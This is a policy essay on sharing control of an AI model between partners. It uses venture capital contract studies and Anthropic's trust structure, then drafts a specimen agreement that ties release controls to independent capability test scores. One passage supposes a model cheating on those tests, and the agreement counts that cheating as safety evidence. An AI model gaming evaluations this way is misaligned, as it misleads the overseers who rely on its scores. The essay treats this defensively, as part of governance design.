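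The founder and the investor in the example agree about every figure but want different things. Contingent payments do little to resolve that kind of conflict, but contingent control can help because it gives the decision to the party whose preferred choice would do less harm in the circumstances. If an AI model is weak, releasing it quickly can do little damage, and waiting mostly holds back a useful product. If a model could cause a disaster, waiting may be the better choice, so control should move towards the cautious partner as the model becomes more capable.

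### Venture capital contracts

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied the contracts behind 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 American venture capital firms between 1986 and 1999. In 18% of the investments, voting control could change hands depending on later events. In the same share, the investors would gain control of the board if the company did badly. One contract gave the investors voting control if profit before interest and tax fell below an agreed amount. Another gave them a majority of the board if the company did not hire a chief executive within nine months.

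Founders gained or kept control when the company did well. In 95% of the investments, the investors' special rights ended automatically if the company sold shares to the public on good enough terms, typically at three times the price the investors had paid. One founder could veto a sale of the company for three years, as long as revenue and profit stayed above 80% of the plan.

Control seldom depended on a technical achievement, however. The table gives the share of investments in which each kind of event could change voting rights or board seats:

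| Event | Voting rights | Board seats |
|---|---|---|
| Financial results | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Other results, such as a drug approval or a patent | 4.2% | 0% |
| A particular action, such as hiring a chief executive | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Failure to pay a dividend or buy back the investors' shares when due | 5.2% | 19.2% |

The trigger for a change in board control was almost always a missed payment, which is easy to prove. Kaplan and Stromberg also found that in volatile, research-heavy industries, founders' shares depended less on explicit targets and more on how long the founders stayed. They suggest that targets are a less reliable sign of success in such industries. AI is one of these industries, so an AI agreement that shifted control based on a test score would go beyond what these investors usually tried. The 14 firms were probably more skilled than average, which makes their caution more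 informative.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outsiders more control as it grew. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company, whose power to elect directors would increase over time and as the company raised money. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, then three, giving them a majority within four years even if the company missed its funding milestones.

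Anthropic wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that it needs more checks as it grows and has more effect on outsiders.

Dates and funding are much easier to verify than a model's abilities, but they are poor measures of danger. If Anthropic had built a dangerous model in a year when it raised little money, the trustees would have gained no extra power.

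Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of its board in 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), reports that Jay Kreps, another of the Trust's four directors, resigned in May and that his seat was still empty in early October. His departure ended the majority, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

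Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Trust can still elect four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors.

Under the original design, shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed, and the required majority rose as the Trust gained power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. If so, the trustees may lose control over the board in a serious dispute with the people who run the company.

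### A specimen agreement

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, share a model that writes software. Alder trains and runs it, and Birch supplies the computers. Alder thinks there is an 80% chance that within a year the model will be able to maintain large business programs without human help, and would sell such a model to anyone. Birch puts the chance at 30%, and fears that such a model could damage customers' systems or help criminals break into them. The companies sign a three-year agreement.

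Every three months, an independent laboratory gives the most capable version of the model 40 programs, each with a month's worth of faults to fix and changes to make. The score is the number of programs the model maintains properly. To guard against leaked answers and selective reporting, the laboratory chooses the programs after the companies have signed, keeps them secret and gives the model one attempt at each. Laboratory staff read the records and mark a program as failed if the model cheated. They also report the cheating to both companies, because it is evidence about safety.

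The companies name the laboratory and two substitutes when they sign, and pay for the tests a year in advance. Neither can then stop the testing by withholding a fee or refusing to agree on a replacement.

Forty programs is a small sample. A model that succeeds half the time would score between 17 and 23 in about 73% of tests, so luck could easily put it on either side of a threshold at 20. The controls therefore tighten in steps:

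| Score | When Alder may release the model | Alder's share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | After a basic safety check by the laboratory | 50% |
| 10–19 | Also after 14 days' notice to Birch, and only to customers who accept monitoring | 53% |
| 20–29 | Also only if the laboratory finds the safeguards adequate | 56% |
| 30–40 | Also only if Birch agrees or a panel of three approves | 60% |

Whatever the score, both companies must agree before either publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. The controls do not loosen merely because nothing has gone wrong. Otherwise, a cautious partner would lose influence after years without incident, even though the danger might still lie ahead.

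Alder's share of the profits rises with the score to pay it for accepting tighter controls. If the model makes $1 billion a year, going from the lowest stage to the highest brings Alder another $100 million. Ignoring the stages in between, Alder expects to gain $80 million from this term, and Birch expects it to cost $30 million. The term is partly a bet, but both companies keep a large share of the profits whatever the result. The extra money also reduces Alder's temptation to hold the score down, as long as it roughly matches what the controls cost Alder.

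Stepped terms are already common where only money is at stake. For example, the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in stages, as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, according to Zinner. Control is harder to divide than money, but Alder and Birch can apply different rules to different kinds of release.

Alder runs the model from day to day. A separate custodian controls the account through which the companies release new versions, and opens it when the laboratory or the panel confirms that the conditions are met. This prevents either company from locking the other out, as Krafton locked out its studio's managers.

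Neither company may act in order to change a score, or consider how a score would affect its profits or control when deciding how to train the model or how much computing power to supply. This wording follows the Auris contract. Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, in *Drafting Guidance from Delaware Supreme Court on Earnouts, Efforts Obligations, and Fraud*, describe it as unusually favourable to sellers. They also recommend naming the products to be used for comparison, so Alder must give the laboratory the same tools and computing power as it gives its own software engineers. A list of forbidden acts would not be enough, because several of the buyer's decisions in the Auris case broke the efforts clause in combination, as Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026) explains.

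Two named engineers from Birch can read all the test records within a week, but must keep them confidential. The laboratory also doesn't need Alder's permission to tell Birch what it found, which avoids redactions like those that limited METR's report on Anthropic.

If the answers leak or the leading models all score above 36, the laboratory replaces the test. It runs several older models on both versions and moves the thresholds to match. For example, if models that scored 20 on the old test score 12 on the new one, a threshold of 20 becomes 12. The Auris contract did not provide for a replacement.

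Disputes about a release go to the panel, whose members and substitutes the companies choose when they sign. The panel has 21 days to decide. Meanwhile, customers keep the last version that both companies accepted, and the new one stays inside Alder. If the panel misses its deadline, the laboratory's recommendation applies until the next test. Anthropic's founders have a similar rule for their controlling share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders.

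Alder expects the model to reach 30 within a year, but a score of 30 has the same effect in the thirteenth month as in the eleventh, unlike the late approval that left the Celgene rights worthless. After three years the joint work ends. Versions already on sale remain available under their existing controls, and neither company may release a new one until they agree who will own the model. They should start negotiating well before then, because whichever company needs the model less will have the advantage. Anthropic has also planned for what follows an expiry. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of the founders have left and their share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms.

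### How the terms hold up

Suppose Alder expects a score above 30 and asks for a delay because the new version is unfinished. The laboratory may test the most capable version that exists, even if it is unfinished. If Alder refuses to hand it over, the controls for the next stage apply at once but Alder's share of the profits does not rise, so Alder gains nothing by waiting. Birch might also want a delay, because missing results would tighten the controls. If Birch causes the delay by withholding computers, the controls stay as they are and Birch pays for replacements. The panel may still struggle to decide whose fault a delay was, since computers break down and unfinished models crash.

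Alder might instead try to redefine the capability by arguing that maintaining a program should include planning the work with users, which the model does badly. With that change, the score would fall from 32 to 18, and Birch would lose its say over general releases. Under the agreement, only the laboratory can change the test, and it must adjust the thresholds so that a model already in the top stage stays there. The companies could also attach worked examples to the contract, as Weinstein and colleagues suggest for earnouts.

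The agreement works less well against a danger that nobody named. A later version might be poor at maintaining programs but excellent at breaking into them, and its score would leave it almost free of controls. A Delaware judge probably would not extend the trigger to cover this, because the companies could have foreseen it. The companies could let the laboratory impose the strictest controls for 90 days when it finds a serious danger of another kind. Birch would want that term, but Alder might refuse it because the laboratory could then impose controls regardless of the score.

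A company may break the agreement. The custodian can stop an ordinary release, but Alder runs the model and could copy the weights to other servers. If an early release would bring Alder $400 million and Birch has an 80% chance of proving the breach and collecting, the penalty must be more than $500 million to deter it. Alder would have to deposit the money in advance, because a company in trouble might be unable to pay later. Even then, Alder's engineers could leave and build a similar model elsewhere. Venture capitalists worry about this too. Kaplan and Stromberg found that in 41% of investments, founders who left early would lose some of their shares, and that in about 70%, founders were barred from working for a competitor.

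Suppose Birch sues because it believes Alder held down the score in March, and the case takes four years, longer than the agreement lasts. If the model improved by 5% a month, it would be about ten times better by then, and a ruling about the March version would be of little use. The agreement limits this problem because each test replaces the last. March's score governs releases only until June, and the court can decide later who owes money.

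Some disputes would recur every quarter, such as whether the agreement covers a team of agents built from several models. Freezing releases until a court decided would favour Birch, because the version on sale would soon be obsolete. The laboratory's recommendation therefore applies after 21 days. If the laboratory is wrong, however, the harm may come long before a court can correct the error.

### When other arrangements are better

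Testing and supervision are expensive. Suppose matching the controls to the model's abilities is worth $20 million a year to the two companies together. If the tests cost $15 million a year and there is a 10% chance each year of a $100 million dispute, the trigger costs $25 million a year on average. The companies would do better with fixed terms, such as permanent monitoring of all customers and an equal split of profits. Fixed terms also suit partners who disagree only slightly or cannot find a reliable test. Microsoft and OpenAI moved towards fixed terms when they replaced most of the provisions that depended on AGI with end dates and a cap.

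A mutual veto is best for decisions that nobody can reverse, if waiting does little harm. Suppose each company would recognise a dangerous model 70% of the time and would wrongly object to a safe one 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, giving both a veto instead of just one cuts the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 30% to 9%, but raises the chance of blocking a safe one from 20% to 36%. The added safety justifies the extra wrongful objections when the decision is whether to publish weights, but not when it is about a minor update. A company can also use its veto to demand something unrelated, as Microsoft did when OpenAI needed its approval to restructure.

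A neutral board can respond to dangers that the contract does not mention, and the partners don't have to define a capability. A board suits partners who can agree on people but not on tests. Venture capital firms and founders often share control this way. In 61% of Kaplan and Stromberg's investments neither side had a majority of the board, and the two sides often chose some directors together. But directors depend on managers for information, and Anthropic's experience suggests that even an empty seat can change who has the majority. Partners can also combine a board with triggers. Kaplan and Stromberg found that investors with a board majority were more likely to make founders' shares and later funding depend on milestones.

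If the companies disagree mainly about what the model will earn, one can buy the other out. Suppose Alder thinks Birch's half is worth $4 billion and Birch thinks it is worth $1.5 billion. Both would be pleased with a sale at $3 billion. But the sale would also give Alder sole control of a model that Birch considers dangerous. To prevent that, Birch would have to buy Alder's half, which Alder values just as highly, for at least $4 billion. If Birch does not have the money, it is like Aghion and Bolton's founder, who cannot pay for a decision however much it matters. A sale would then put the richer company in charge, which may not have better judgment.

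Building separate systems makes sense if the companies want different products and competition wouldn't make either one rush. They would pay for training twice but have far less to argue about. But Birch would have no say over Alder's model. If Birch estimates the annual chance of a serious accident at 4% for the shared model and 10% for one that Alder controls alone, building a safe model of its own would not reduce the 10% risk.

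### Partners with no court above them

If Alder and Birch were countries, several of these terms would be much weaker. Whichever country hosted the custodian could seize the account or the deposit. Countries can ask the International Court of Justice to settle a dispute, but nobody can force a powerful country to obey the judgment. The panel's decisions would likewise be advice in effect. A government could also limit access by calling its records military secrets and turning the inspectors away.

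The countries would have to rely on terms that each can enforce by itself. For example, they could run the model only on computers that need regular approval from both, so that either could stop it without going to court. This arrangement would fail if one country secretly copied the weights.

Small steps would matter more for countries than they do for companies. Suppose breaking the agreement would bring one country a one-time gain of $10 billion, while cooperation is worth $2 billion a year to it. Ignoring interest, it would keep the agreement only if it expected cooperation to last more than five more years. If it could gain only $1 billion by breaking the agreement at any one step, just over six months would be enough. But losing later cooperation would not deter a country that thought one breach would give it lasting military superiority.

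A fixed end date would also become dangerous, because in the final months neither country would have much cooperation left to lose by cheating. An agreement that continued until one of them gave a year's notice would postpone the problem, but both would have the same reason to cheat during that year.
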